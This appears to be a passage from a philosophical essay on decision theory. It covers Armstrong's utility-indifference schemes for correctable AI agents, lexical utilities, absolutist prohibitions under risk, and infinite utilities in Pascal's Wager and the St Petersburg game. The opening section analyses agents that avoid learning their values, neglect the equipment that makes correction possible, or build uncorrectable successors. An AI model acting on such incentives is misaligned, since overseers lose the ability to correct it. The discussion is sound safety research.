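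The clause about facts is necessary because some answers mix facts with values. Suppose the agent can make either three of the easier thing or one of the harder thing, and will find out which is easier before it acts. If it never asks about value, it will make three of the easier thing and expect a utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose it knows that, if it asks, someone will reliably tell it that the harder thing is the right one. It would then make one of the harder thing, for a utility of 1, so it would rather not ask. Its average credence that cake is the right one would be 0.5 whether or not it asks. But given that cake is easier, asking would take that credence to 0, and the full condition requires it to be 0 before the agent asks.

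Armstrong admits that he doesn't know how to build such an agent, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful. His second remedy drops the idea that the agent is learning which values are correct. It simply pays the agent for any loss when its utility function changes from u to v. After the change, the agent maximizes

v − E(v given the change) + E(u given no change)

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 6 under its present function u if nothing changes, and 2 under the new function v if it changes. When it changes, it receives a constant of 6 − 2 = 4. It therefore expects 6 in both cases, so before the change it acts purely on u and has no reason to prevent or hasten the change. Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't alter any preference, so after the change the agent acts purely on v. To keep "no change" a real possibility, Armstrong sends the signal through a device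 with a tiny chance of blocking it.

This agent will accept correction, but it has no reason to protect the equipment that makes correction possible. It might also build other agents that nobody can correct. Until the change, it acts only on u, so it would destroy anything it was about to value if doing so brought a slight gain in u. In terms of Pettigrew's average, it gives its future self no weight.

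## Utilities ranked in strict tiers

Every utility function so far has put all outcomes on a single scale, which can't represent someone who wouldn't accept any risk of death for any sum of money. We can describe her with a lexical utility, which is an ordered list of numbers, one for each tier. We compare two lists by their first entries and look at later entries only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second.

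Utilities ranked in strict tiers violate continuity. Suppose there are three outcomes, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0, 0). A is better than B because its first entry is higher. B is better than C because they tie on the first entry and B is higher on the second. By continuity, a gamble that gives A with probability p, and C otherwise, should be worse than B for some p above zero. But the gamble's expected utility is (p, 0), since we average each entry separately, and (p, 0) ranks above (0, 1) for any p above zero. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of A is therefore better than B for certain.

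### Hausner's theorem

*Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (Pedersen and Alexander, 2025) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered lexical utilities. Melvin Hausner worked out the theory in 1954. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states his theorem for a finite set of outcomes. An agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence exactly when we can assign each outcome a finite list of numbers such that the agent always prefers the lottery whose expected list ranks higher. If continuity also holds, one number per outcome is enough, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. So an agent that violates only continuity still maximizes expected utility, but its utilities have tiers.

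Lexical utilities leave us more freedom than the choice of a zero and a unit. With two tiers, these new utilities represent the same preferences as the old ones:

u₁′ = a × u₁ + b

u₂′ = c × u₂ + d × u₁ + e

Here a and c must be positive, and b, d and e can be any numbers. The term d × u₁ doesn't change the ranking, because the second tier matters only when two options tie in the first, and the term then adds the same amount to both. We can't add part of the second tier to the first, because the second could then outweigh the first.

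If d is −500 and we leave everything else alone, A becomes (1, −500), while B and C stay the same. The agent's preferences among gambles on these three outcomes don't change. So there is no fact about how far apart A and B are in the second tier, and an agent that lowered A's second entry to −500 would not have revised its utilities.

Pedersen and Alexander replace finite lists with power series such as 3 − 2ε + 5ε², where ε is positive but smaller than every positive real number. The greater of two series is the one with the larger coefficient at the first term where they differ, so this series ranks just as the list (3, −2, 5) would. But a series can have infinitely many terms, and we can multiply two series as well as add them. Pedersen and Alexander prove that such series can represent complete preferences among gambles if the preferences meet a certain standard of coherence, whether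 or not they are continuous.

Credences can have tiers too. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) gives the example of someone who thinks a random point on a sphere could lie exactly on the equator, but is less likely to lie there than inside any given triangle, however small. If her credence that the point is on the equator is ε, a bet that pays 1 if it is there has an expected utility of ε, the same as a guaranteed prize worth ε. The rescaling problem therefore comes up again, because a failure of continuity could mean that she cares very little about a prize or that she thinks it very unlikely.

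### Tiers in a series of choices

Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem to agents that make one choice after another, with AI safety as a possible application. They consider a disaster so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery that avoids it. They prove that two tiers are enough if continuity holds among the safe lotteries. The disaster has utility (−1, 0), and every safe outcome has utility (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility. The agent maximizes its chance of avoiding disaster, and uses u only to choose between equally safe options.

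They then assume that what has already happened doesn't affect the agent's preferences about what comes next. Suppose an event brings a reward r, and the future after it has utility (v₁, v₂). The event and that future together have utility

(v₁, (1 + v₁) × r + g × v₂)

where g is a positive discount factor and 1 + v₁ is the chance that the future contains no disaster. For example, a robot earns a reward of 10 and then faces a 20% risk of disaster, with nothing else at stake. The future is worth (−0.2, 0), so the whole sequence is worth (−0.2, 8). The reward counts only in the 80% of cases where no disaster follows.

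If there are finitely many situations and the agent discounts the future, an agent with tiered utilities, like one with ordinary utilities, has a best policy that picks one definite act in each situation and is best from every starting point. An agent that maximizes reward subject to a limit on risk, which is another common way to build in safety, may have no such policy. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the robot can choose a plan with a reward of 100 and a 10% risk, or a plan with no reward and no risk. It does best to toss a coin between them, for an expected reward of 50 at a risk of exactly 5%. The coin toss then ranks above both plans, so a limit on risk violates independence as well as continuity, whereas tiers violate only continuity.

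### How rarely the lower tiers matter

An agent with tiered utilities must accept any loss in the second tier for even the smallest gain in the first. Suppose the doctor puts her patient's survival in the first tier and comfort in the second. One drug gives a 99% chance of survival and has no side effects. Another raises that chance by one in a billion but causes a year of severe pain. She has to prescribe the painful drug, even if the pain would last fifty years instead of one.

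In an example from Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, an official is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. This would please passengers, but it might kill pedestrians who cross the road carelessly. She thinks that no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a death, so safety goes in the first tier. Lee-Stronach uses these illustrative numbers:

| | Pedestrians careless (0.05) | Pedestrians careful (0.95) | Expected utility |
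|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | (−1000, 1) | (0, 1) | (−50, 1) |
| Keep the limit | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−0.1, −1) |

She keeps the limit because −0.1 is better than −50. If she gave every death a utility of minus infinity instead, both options would score minus infinity and she couldn't rank them. The passengers' satisfaction would affect her decision only if both options scored exactly the same on safety. Even if we changed their 1 to a trillion, she would still keep the limit.

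Exact ties are rare when credences can be any real number. If keeping the limit scores −0.1 on safety, raising it must also score exactly −0.1 for a tie, and slight new evidence about pedestrians could break it. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate their theory with an agent on a small grid where several squares carry the same 10% risk. From one starting square, two routes are equally safe, so the agent takes the one with more reward. Real options are rarely so evenly matched. Michael Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that nearly every contingent claim has a nonzero probability given our evidence. Nearly everything we do therefore has some chance of affecting whatever is in the top tier.

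The same thing happens when the top tier contains something good. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Huemer replies that almost anyone trained as an artist has some chance of producing a masterpiece. If any such chance takes priority, all charitable money should go to art and none to people whose lives are barely worth living. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* applies tiers to severe environmental harms such as catastrophic climate change. If avoiding catastrophe simply takes the top tier, cost can't affect the choice between two policies whose chances of catastrophe differ at all.

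We could give the lower tiers more influence by treating near ties as ties. Shakerinava and colleagues report that an algorithm Wray and colleagues published in 2015 allows each tier some slack. But treating near ties as ties can produce circular preferences when we compare options two at a time. Suppose we ignore differences in risk of up to one percentage point, and three options have risks of 0%, 0.8% and 1.6% and comfort levels of 0, 1 and 2. The middle option beats the safest on comfort, and the riskiest beats the middle one on comfort. But the safest beats the riskiest on safety, because their risks differ by more than a point.

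### Whether rationality requires continuity

The usual argument for continuity is that people cross the street for a dropped $10 bill. Martin Smith gives a similar example in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. Many of us would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, despite a chance of perhaps one in 10 million that someone will die in an accident.

These habits suggest that most people don't really put death in a higher tier than money or headaches, but they don't show that doing so would be irrational. Someone who did would stay at home and might think the rest of us are careless.

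A trader also can't exploit her just because her utilities have tiers. Suppose her credences and utilities stay fixed, the value of her bets together is the sum of their separate values, and she accepts only bets whose expected utility ranks above (0, 0). Then the expected utility of all her bets together also ranks above (0, 0), whereas a set of bets that made her worse off for certain would rank below it. Pedersen and Alexander's standard of coherence generalizes the sure-loss test that Bruno de Finetti used for probability, and they show that preferences can meet it without being continuous.

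Continuity doesn't seem to be a requirement of consistency in the way that transitivity is. It lets a single number represent the utility of each outcome, and it rules out one good being so much more important than another that any chance of the first, however small, outweighs the second. Whether any two goods are related like that is a question about what is valuable. Martin Smith notes that many people think we should never risk a severe harm for a minor benefit, whatever the odds. I expect many of the same people would drive to the pharmacy for a minor benefit despite the small risk of a serious crash, so their principle would conflict with their judgment about the particular case.

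### Absolute prohibitions and risk

Tiers look like a natural way to represent absolute moral prohibitions. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that knowingly punishing someone for a crime they didn't commit is wrong whatever the consequences. But a court can never be completely certain that a defendant is guilty.

Michael Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, press this problem with the case of a skier who is about to cause several deaths. We can save the victims only by killing the skier, and we don't know whether the skier is endangering them on purpose. Smith and Jackson assume that an absolutist would forbid the killing if the threat were unintentional. The question is then how likely it must be that the threat is unintentional before the prohibition applies.

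Huemer considers three answers, which we can apply to the court. If any chance of innocence rules out punishment, the court can never punish anyone. If the prohibition applies only when innocence is certain, it will almost never apply. The third answer is to set a threshold. For example, the court might be allowed to convict if enough good would come of it and the chance of punishing an innocent person is below 5%.

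Suppose two defendants in unrelated cases each have a 4% chance of being innocent, so that each conviction passes the test. The chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the pair of convictions fails it. The theory therefore permits each conviction, whether or not the court makes the other, but forbids making both.

Some acts are fine on their own but wrong together. In Huemer's example, cutting either of two wires will defuse a bomb, but cutting both will set it off, so it is wrong to cut one if you also cut the other. The two convictions don't affect each other in this way, so it is hard to see why one should count against the other.

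Lexical expected utility avoids this conflict because expected violations add up. Each conviction scores −0.04 in the first tier, and the pair scores −0.08. But if acquittal carries no risk in that tier, the court must always acquit. A threshold lets the court convict, but it causes the same kind of problem as the 5% limit on the robot's risk.

One reply applies the threshold to all of a person's acts together. If the limit is a 5% total chance of convicting an innocent person, a jury that has convicted one defendant with a 4% chance of innocence would need about 99% certainty to convict another. Huemer objects that the standard of proof would then depend on which other cases the jurors had decided. And if the limit covered the convictions of every jury together, the courts would reach it after about a thousand convictions, even if each had only a 0.005% chance of being mistaken.

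Another reply is to limit the risk to each individual instead of the total risk. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war in two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million non-combatants. If the limit is 10% per person, he may not shoot the brother but may destroy a city, since nobody in the ten cities faces more than a 10% risk. This seems a decisive objection to using an individual limit alone.

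Lee-Stronach argues that the problem arises from an assumption most absolutists don't need. Michael Smith and Jackson define absolutism as prohibiting acts because of what they are like in themselves, regardless of the alternatives. A theory can instead compare the available acts, for example by how likely each is to violate the prohibition. Then some act is always permissible, even if all of them are risky. (Lee-Stronach's later paper, *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves formal results about which kinds of theory face the problem.) Comparing acts would help the court if acquitting dangerous people also risked violations in the top tier. It doesn't help someone deciding whether to drive to the pharmacy if staying at home carries no risk of a death.

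### Two ways to allow small risks

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) defend absolutism using orthodox expected utility theory. As Martin Smith describes the method, each further headache counts for less than the one before. Suppose the first has a utility of −1, the second adds −1/2, the third adds −1/4, and so on. However many people have headaches, the total never reaches −2. If a death has a utility of −2 million, it is worse than any number of headaches.

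A one-in-10-million chance of a death then has an expected utility of −0.2, so you should drive to the pharmacy to cure a single headache. But no number of headaches would justify a risk of death above one in a million, because the expected loss would be more than 2 points. The threshold comes from the utilities themselves, and continuity holds because they are ordinary numbers.

The drawback, as Martin Smith points out, is that we have to value different people's wellbeing differently. Suppose three strangers already have headaches that you can't cure. Your friend's headache is then the fourth and adds only −1/8, or −0.125. Curing it would gain less than the 0.2 points you lose by driving, so you should leave your friend to suffer. It is very odd that the headaches of people you can't help should affect whether you help your friend.

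The alternative is to keep the tiers but ignore risks in the top one when they are small enough. Lee-Stronach proposed this, and Martin Smith developed it into a decision rule. We discard every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, scale up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1, and compare the expected lists as before. With a threshold of one in 5 million, we ignore the chance of a fatal accident. Driving then scores (0, 0), and letting your friend suffer a headache scores (0, −1). Martin Smith concludes only that you may drive, so you may also count the risk and stay at home.

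The agent needs to remember which outcomes it has discarded, because new evidence can make them matter again. In one of his examples, an act has three possible outcomes with probabilities of 99%, 0.99% and 0.01%, and the threshold is 0.1%. The agent ignores the 0.01% outcome. But if it learns that the 99% outcome won't happen, the probability of the ignored outcome rises to 1%, well above the threshold.

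Suppose a pile contains 10 million identical pills, one poisoned and the rest painkillers. If you give your friend a pill at random, the risk of death is one in 10 million, the same as for the drive, so the rule permits it. But this is harder to accept than the drive. The rule may also break down. If we list a separate outcome for each pill, every outcome has a probability of one in 10 million, so we would have to discard them all and would have nothing left to average. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) also discusses how rules that ignore small chances can depend on how we divide up the possibilities.

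Martin Smith proposes deciding which risks are negligible by how abnormal an outcome would be, instead of how improbable. A fatal crash on a short drive would be abnormal, but picking the poisoned pill seems as normal as picking any other. This might explain why we feel differently about the two cases, though Smith's proposal means treating equal probabilities of death unequally.

Huemer's problem about combining acts also returns if we ignore small probabilities. Suppose 10 million people each drive to a pharmacy to cure one headache. Each driver is allowed to ignore the risk of killing someone, but the chance that at least one drive kills someone is about 63%. An official who had to approve or ban all the drives together couldn't ignore that chance, and so would have to ban drives that each person is allowed to make.

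These problems might lead us to give up strict tiers. Lee-Stronach notes that John Rawls, who coined the term "lexical priority", regarded it only as a useful approximation in his own theory. Huemer prefers to give important moral reasons a large but finite weight, multiplied by the probability that they apply. Suppose a death is as bad as a billion headaches, and driving to get a headache cure carries a one-in-10-million risk of death. That risk is as bad as 100 headaches, so you shouldn't drive to cure just one. Anyone who thinks you should must regard a death as less bad than 10 million headaches. If each headache counts equally, they must then also prefer one certain death to 10 million headaches, a conclusion that believers in lexical priority want to deny.

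## Outcomes of infinite value

Another way to put one good above all others is to keep a single scale and give that good infinite utility, a value greater than every finite utility. The best-known example is Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument by Blaise Pascal that it is rational to believe in God whatever the evidence, as long as God might exist. (An act can also have infinite expected utility when every possible prize is finite, which raises separate problems.)

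### The Wager and the evidence

Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, breaks Pascal's argument into three premises. The first is that rationality requires a credence above zero that God exists. The second is that wagering for God has infinite utility if God exists, and every other outcome has finite utility. The third is that rationality requires choosing the act with the highest expected utility, if there is one. Pascal knew that people can't decide to believe, so "wagering for God" means taking up a way of life that encourages belief.

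With invented finite numbers, the problem looks like this:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | 20 |
| Do not wager | 30 | 30 |

Suppose a woman has credence 0.5 that God exists. Wagering has an expected utility of 0.5 × ∞ + 0.5 × 20 = ∞, while not wagering has an expected utility of 30. She then studies the evidence and lowers her credence to one in a million. Since 0.000001 × ∞ is still ∞, she should wager just as before. If salvation had been worth a million points instead, the expected utility of wagering would have fallen from 500,010 to about 21, and she should have stopped wagering.

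More evidence of the same kind wouldn't change her decision, because when she conditionalizes on evidence that is a thousand or a billion times more likely if there is no God, her credence shrinks but stays above zero. Her credence reaches zero only if she learns something she had been certain could not happen if God existed. Otherwise, only a change in how much she values salvation can alter her decision. Hájek notes that many authors think a rational agent gives zero credence only to contradictions. If they are right, and God's existence is not a contradiction, her credence can never rationally reach zero, which leaves only her utilities to revise.

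### Tossing a coin over salvation

The argument is flawed even if we accept all three premises. Suppose the woman tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Her expected utility is half of infinity plus half of 30, which is also infinite. So the coin toss is as good as wagering outright, and so is wagering only if she wins next week's lottery. Hájek develops this mixed-strategies objection from points by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff.

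Hájek then extends the argument to everything else she might do. If she goes for a beer instead, there is some chance that she will end up wagering for God anyway, so going for a beer also has infinite expected utility. For the doctor from earlier sections, treating and not treating would be equally good, because either might be followed by a religious conversion. All acts would be equally good, and practical reasoning would be useless.

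Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, replies that the woman will face the choice again if the coin lands tails. Whatever made it rational to toss the coin makes it rational to toss it again, and so on until it lands heads. She can foresee this, so she may as well wager now. But Monton admits that she could instead plan to start believing in fifty years. That plan has infinite expected utility as long as she might live that long, and no coin toss will interrupt it. The reply also doesn't work for people who might come to believe without trying, since their ordinary lives already have infinite expected utility.

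Multiplying ∞ by any positive probability gives ∞ again, which breaks the independence axiom. Chen and Rubio (2020) show this in *Surreal Decisions* with two gambles on a coin toss. Both pay an infinite prize on heads, but on tails the first pays 10,000 and the second pays nothing. The first gamble is clearly better, yet both have an expected utility of ∞.

### Rival gods

Pascal considered one god, but Denis Diderot pointed out in the eighteenth century that others are possible. If two gods each offer infinite happiness to their own followers, worshipping either has infinite expected utility, however unlikely that god is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. The infinite reward could even come from a machine that produced endless pleasure.

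If each god also condemns the other's followers to eternal torment, worshipping either one could bring an infinite good or an infinite harm. The expected utility then includes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Chen and Rubio point out that expected utility theory then can't even compare a 90% chance of infinite good and a 10% chance of infinite harm with a 10% chance of infinite good and a 90% chance of infinite harm.

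### Infinite numbers that behave like finite ones

One repair is to replace ∞ with an infinite number that obeys the ordinary rules of arithmetic, such as one of John Conway's infinite surreal numbers. Conway built each surreal number from two sets of numbers already constructed, placing it above everything in the left set and below everything in the right set. Two empty sets give 0. If the left set contains 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the right set is empty, the result is ω, which is larger than every whole number. The surreal numbers also include ω + 1, ω − 1, ω/2 and ω², as well as infinitesimals such as 1/ω, which is positive but smaller than every positive real number.

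If salvation has utility ω, wagering at credence 0.5 has an expected utility of 0.5ω + 10. The coin toss gives half of that plus half of 30, or 0.25ω + 20. Wagering is better by 0.25ω − 10, which is infinite. The previously undefined sums are also defined now, because ω − ω is 0. The gamble with a 90% chance of ω and a 10% chance of −ω has an expected utility of 0.9ω − 0.1ω = 0.8ω, and its reverse has −0.8ω.

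Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, gets the same results using the hyperreal numbers, another extension of the real numbers with infinite and infinitesimal members. Edward McClennen had objected that infinite utilities violate continuity, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes, so nothing justifies maximizing them. Herzberg responds by proving a version of the theorem in which the probabilities can be hyperreal too, and Chen and Rubio prove one for surreals. Both versions keep a form of continuity, because a gamble can now offer an infinitesimal chance of salvation, which may be worth only a finite amount.

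### A list with two entries

Another of Hájek's repairs uses lexical utilities, with salvation in the top tier. Salvation has utility (1, 0), and a finite outcome worth 30 has utility (0, 30). The first entry of an act's expected utility is then its chance of salvation, and the second is its expected finite value.

Wagering scores (0.5, 10), the coin toss (0.25, 20) and not wagering (0, 30). Wagering wins because it has the highest first entry. Each score uses the same two numbers that appeared with ω.

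Hájek also derives the first entries without using tiers. Suppose salvation is worth one point a day forever, and earthly goods stop at death. Over an infinite time, the average daily utility of salvation is 1 and that of any earthly life is 0. The expected averages are therefore 0.5 for wagering, 0.25 for the coin toss and 0 for not wagering.

### Relative utilities

Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, doesn't give salvation any utility of its own. Bartha works with ratios, which compare an outcome A with an outcome B as measured from a base point Z that is no better than either. For ordinary utilities, the ratio is

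U(A, B; Z) = (u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z))

In the doctor's original table, treating a healthy patient was worth 90, leaving a healthy patient untreated 100, and leaving an infected patient untreated 0. With the third outcome as the baseline, the utility of the first relative to the second is 0.9. This ratio stays the same if we change the zero or the unit of the scale.

The ratio is infinite if the agent ranks every gamble between A and Z at least as high as B for certain, however small the chance of A. This definition refers only to preferences, so it needs no infinite quantities. Bartha proves that if the agent's preferences satisfy the usual axioms except continuity, the relative utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of its prizes' relative utilities.

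To choose between acts, we compare everything with the best possible outcome. Relative to salvation, salvation scores 1 and any finite outcome scores 0. At credence 0.5, wagering therefore scores 0.5 and the coin toss 0.25:

| | Using ∞ | Using ω | Two entries | Relative to salvation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | 0.5ω + 10 | (0.5, 10) | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin | ∞ | 0.25ω + 20 | (0.25, 20) | 0.25 |
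| Do not wager | 30 | 30 | (0, 30) | 0 |

If everything were compared with a finite outcome instead, wagering and the coin toss would both score ∞ and tie again. But comparing with salvation hides differences between finite prizes. For example, a gamble with a half chance of an infinite prize scores 0.5 whether it adds 10,000 or nothing to that chance. Bartha handles such ties by eliminating any act that another dominates and then, if necessary, comparing the remaining acts from a new base point.

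Bartha's definition also changes what the Wager can achieve. Saying that salvation has infinite utility for someone just means that she would give up any earthly good for any chance of it. Bartha accepts that the argument has no force for anyone who doesn't already have that preference, and the argument can't persuade her to adopt it.

### When evidence matters again

All three repairs make an act's value depend on its chance of leading to salvation, but they don't make the original Wager sensitive to evidence about God. If the woman's credence falls to one in a million, wagering is worth about 0.000001ω + 20, which is still infinitely more than 30. Hájek required every repair to preserve this insensitivity, since otherwise the argument would no longer be Pascal's.

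The conclusion is the same if she might end up wagering anyway. Suppose that if she doesn't wager now, there is a 10% chance that she will later. If c is her credence in God, the infinite part of her expected utility is cω if she wagers now and 0.1cω if she doesn't. Lowering c reduces both by the same proportion, so evidence about God can't change her decision, although evidence about what she is likely to do could.

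When there are rival gods, a change in credences can change which option is best. Chen and Rubio imagine someone who can worship Zeus, Athena or Apollo, or be an atheist. Zeus rewards his own followers with infinite utility ω and gives everyone else −ω. Athena gives everyone ω. Apollo gives atheists ω and everyone else −ω. If there are no gods, life is worth 100 whatever the person chose. With credences of 0.5 in Zeus, 0.3 in Athena, 0.1 in Apollo and 0.1 in no god, worshipping Zeus is worth 0.5ω + 0.3ω − 0.1ω + 10 = 0.7ω + 10, and atheism is worth −0.1ω + 10. If the credences change to 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, worshipping Zeus is worth 0.1ω + 50 and atheism 0.3ω + 50, so the person should become an atheist.

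Two-entry lists give the same answers if the first entry is the chance of the infinite good minus the chance of the infinite harm. With these payoffs, worshipping Zeus is better than atheism exactly when Zeus is likelier than Apollo. Evidence about which god is likelier therefore matters a great deal, but earthly goods matter only when the two are exactly equally likely.

Bartha's method also favours the more likely god. Suppose we give a credence of 0.3 to god A, 0.1 to god B and 0.6 to no god, and each god saves its followers and damns everyone else. If we measure from damnation, salvation scores 1 and damnation 0, so nothing is negative. Worshipping A scores 0.3 plus whatever the 60% chance of an ordinary life adds. Worshipping B scores 0.1 plus the same amount, so worshipping A scores higher.

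This sensitivity to evidence disappears if one god offers a larger kind of infinity. Suppose Apollo gives atheists ω² instead of ω. Since ω² is infinitely larger than ω, atheism has the higher expected utility at any ordinary positive credence in Apollo. The person's credence in Apollo could fall from 0.1 to one in a million without changing the decision, just as the woman's credence in God fell without changing hers.

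Bartha discusses a similar choice between a god who offers endless finite happiness and a less likely one who offers endless infinite happiness. Someone who always chose the bigger prize would give up certain ordinary salvation for a tiny chance of the better kind, and would probably end up with only a finite life. Bartha thinks it more reasonable to treat the two salvations as equal when the alternative is an earthly life, and so to choose the likelier god. Both salvations then have the same entry in the top tier and differ only in lower tiers. Bartha offers this as prudent advice, not as a requirement of rationality. That seems right, because neither preference is inconsistent.

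### Which infinite number to use

Pascal's argument does not determine whether salvation is worth ω, 2ω or ω². Herzberg compares this to the free choice of zero and unit in any utility scale. That is a fair answer if there is one infinite good and all credences are real numbers. An act with a higher chance of salvation is then better than one with a lower chance whichever value we choose, so wagering beats the coin toss. A believer who raised the value of salvation from ω to 2ω would not change any preference among such gambles.

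The choice does matter if there is also an infinite harm. If salvation is worth ω, a gamble with a 90% chance of salvation and a 10% chance of damnation is worth 0.8ω when damnation is −ω, but −0.1ω when it is −10ω. So the agent has to decide how bad damnation is compared with how good salvation is, which is a real question about her values.

The choice of representation also matters if credences can be infinitesimal, a possibility that Graham Oppy raised. If the woman's credence in God is 1/ω and salvation is worth ω, their product is 1. Wagering is then worth about 21, less than the 30 for not wagering. If salvation is worth ω², the product is ω and she should wager. With the two-entry list, she should wager in either case, because even an infinitesimal first entry outranks zero.

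Chen and Rubio argue that evidence could make a credence infinitesimal. They imagine Blaise, who holds a ticket that may entitle him to salvation and won't sell it at any price. After seeing a great deal of evidence that the ticket is fake, he would sell it for a finite sum but still wouldn't give it away. They infer that he now has only an infinitesimal credence that the ticket is genuine.

But if his credence started as an ordinary positive number, he can't reach an infinitesimal one by conditionalizing unless the evidence was infinitely more likely to appear if the ticket was fake than if it was genuine, and ordinary evidence isn't that strong. He may instead be willing to sell now because he still has a small real credence in the ticket but gives salvation a large finite utility. His asking price is consistent with both explanations, and in the second he has revised his utilities.

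### Whether salvation can be bettered

Pascal wrote that adding one to infinity adds nothing to it, which Hájek interprets as meaning that nothing could be better than salvation. This holds if salvation is worth ∞, since ∞ + 1 = ∞, but not if it is worth ω, since ω + 1 is greater than ω and ω² is infinitely greater. The two-entry list does not allow a larger first entry, but we could always add an entry for a third kind of good that outranks the other two.

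Hájek concludes that any version of the Wager faces a dilemma. If neither adding to salvation nor multiplying it by a probability changes its value, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is as good as wagering. If both change it, salvation falls far short of the best possible thing. A successful version would need a value that probabilities can reduce but additions can't raise, and Hájek sees no prospect of finding one.

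Herzberg found a set of utilities that includes an infinite value but still ranks different chances of getting it. It consists of the real numbers, an infinite value I, and its fractions qI, for every q above 0 and up to 1. The fractions rank by size, so if God has a 0.5 probability of existing, wagering is worth 0.5I and is better than tossing a coin to decide whether to wager, which is worth 0.25I. But adding a finite amount to I or one of its fractions leaves it unchanged, so finite goods no longer count once there is any chance of salvation. A half chance of salvation plus 10,000 is no better than a half chance plus nothing. Herzberg's theorem justifying these utilities therefore assumes an agent who is indifferent among all outcomes other than salvation, which few believers are.

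Bartha avoids the dilemma differently, by never saying how large the value of salvation is. He treats it as infinite relative to every earthly good but leaves open whether anything is better. He may be right to leave this open. Chen and Rubio doubt that it would be rational to consider salvation plus an apple no better than salvation alone, and Herzberg suggests that even someone in heaven might be better off if the people she loved were saved too. If an agent has such preferences, her utilities should reflect them.

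### Whether preferences ever require an infinite utility

For a single infinite good and ordinary credences, aω + b and the list (a, b) always give the same ranking, so a list can replace the infinite number. More complicated cases may need longer lists, but the same approach works. McCarthy and colleagues cite a 1952 result by Hausner and Wendel that any ordered vector space, meaning any fully ranked system of values that we can add and multiply by real numbers, fits inside a system of lists ranked entry by entry, though the lists may have to be infinitely long. Conversely, any such system of lists fits inside the power series of Pedersen and Alexander.

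Infinitesimal credences don't change this. When the woman's credence in God was 1/ω and salvation was worth ω, wagering had an expected utility of about 21. A list can record this as roughly (0, 21) instead of (1/ω, 20), with further entries for any infinitesimal remainder. The first entry is then no longer simply the chance of salvation, because an infinitesimal chance of salvation is recorded as a finite good in the second entry. *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (Brickhill and Horsten 2018) shows that a large class of probabilities with infinitesimal values can also be ranked entry by entry.

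Lists can represent some preferences that Chen and Rubio's theory can't. In one of their examples, Theresa thinks Odin slightly more likely than Ra, and each offers a salvation worth ω. If the gap between her credences is an ordinary number, no amount of money will persuade her to worship Ra. But if the gap is 1/ω, worshipping Odin is only one point better, and a bribe worth two points should change her mind. Chen and Rubio admit that they can't represent someone who would refuse every bribe, however small the gap. A two-entry list can represent such a person, because any difference in the first entry determines the preference, whatever the second entries are.

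Infinite numbers are still convenient, because we can multiply them by infinitesimal credences directly. But no preference that satisfies independence seems to require them. A list can represent everything that plain ∞ can except indifference between a half chance of salvation and a certainty of it, and that indifference violates independence. So someone who stops regarding salvation as infinitely valuable has done the same thing as someone who moves it from the top tier to the tier of ordinary goods.

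## Whether to revise utilities or credences when vast stakes take over

An option can have an infinite expected value even if every possible prize is finite. The standard example is the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. She wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 if it happens on the third, and so on. Her chances of winning these prizes are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so each prize adds $1 to her expected winnings, which are infinite because there are infinitely many prizes. If she cares only about expected winnings, she should pay any finite price to play. Yet she has a three in four chance of winning no more than $4, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out.

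The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli responded by revising the utilities. An extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many, so he took utility to be the logarithm of wealth. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) uses a simple version that applies the logarithm to the prize alone. The game's expected utility is then 2 ln 2 = ln 4, so playing is worth the same as a certain $4.

His cousin Nicolaus changed how probabilities are treated instead. In a 1714 letter that *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) quotes, he suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The naturalist Buffon later took the same view. If we ignore every chance below one in 10,000, only the first thirteen prizes count, and the game is worth about $13.

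A logarithmic utility function doesn't help if the prizes grow faster. Suppose they are e², e⁴, e⁸ and e¹⁶ dollars, or about $7, $55, $2,981 and $8.9 million, and continue in the same way. Their logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the expected utility is infinite again. The mathematician Karl Menger saw in 1934 that the same problem arises for any unbounded utility function, since we can always find prizes whose utilities grow this fast. It doesn't arise for a bounded one, because if no prize can have a utility above 100, the expected utility can't be above 100 either.

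Ignoring small chances keeps the expected value finite but doesn't always make it sensible. The thirteenth of the bigger prizes is a dollar amount with more than 3,500 digits. A player who valued every dollar equally would still give up everything she owned for a one in 8,192 chance of winning it.

### Pascal's mugging

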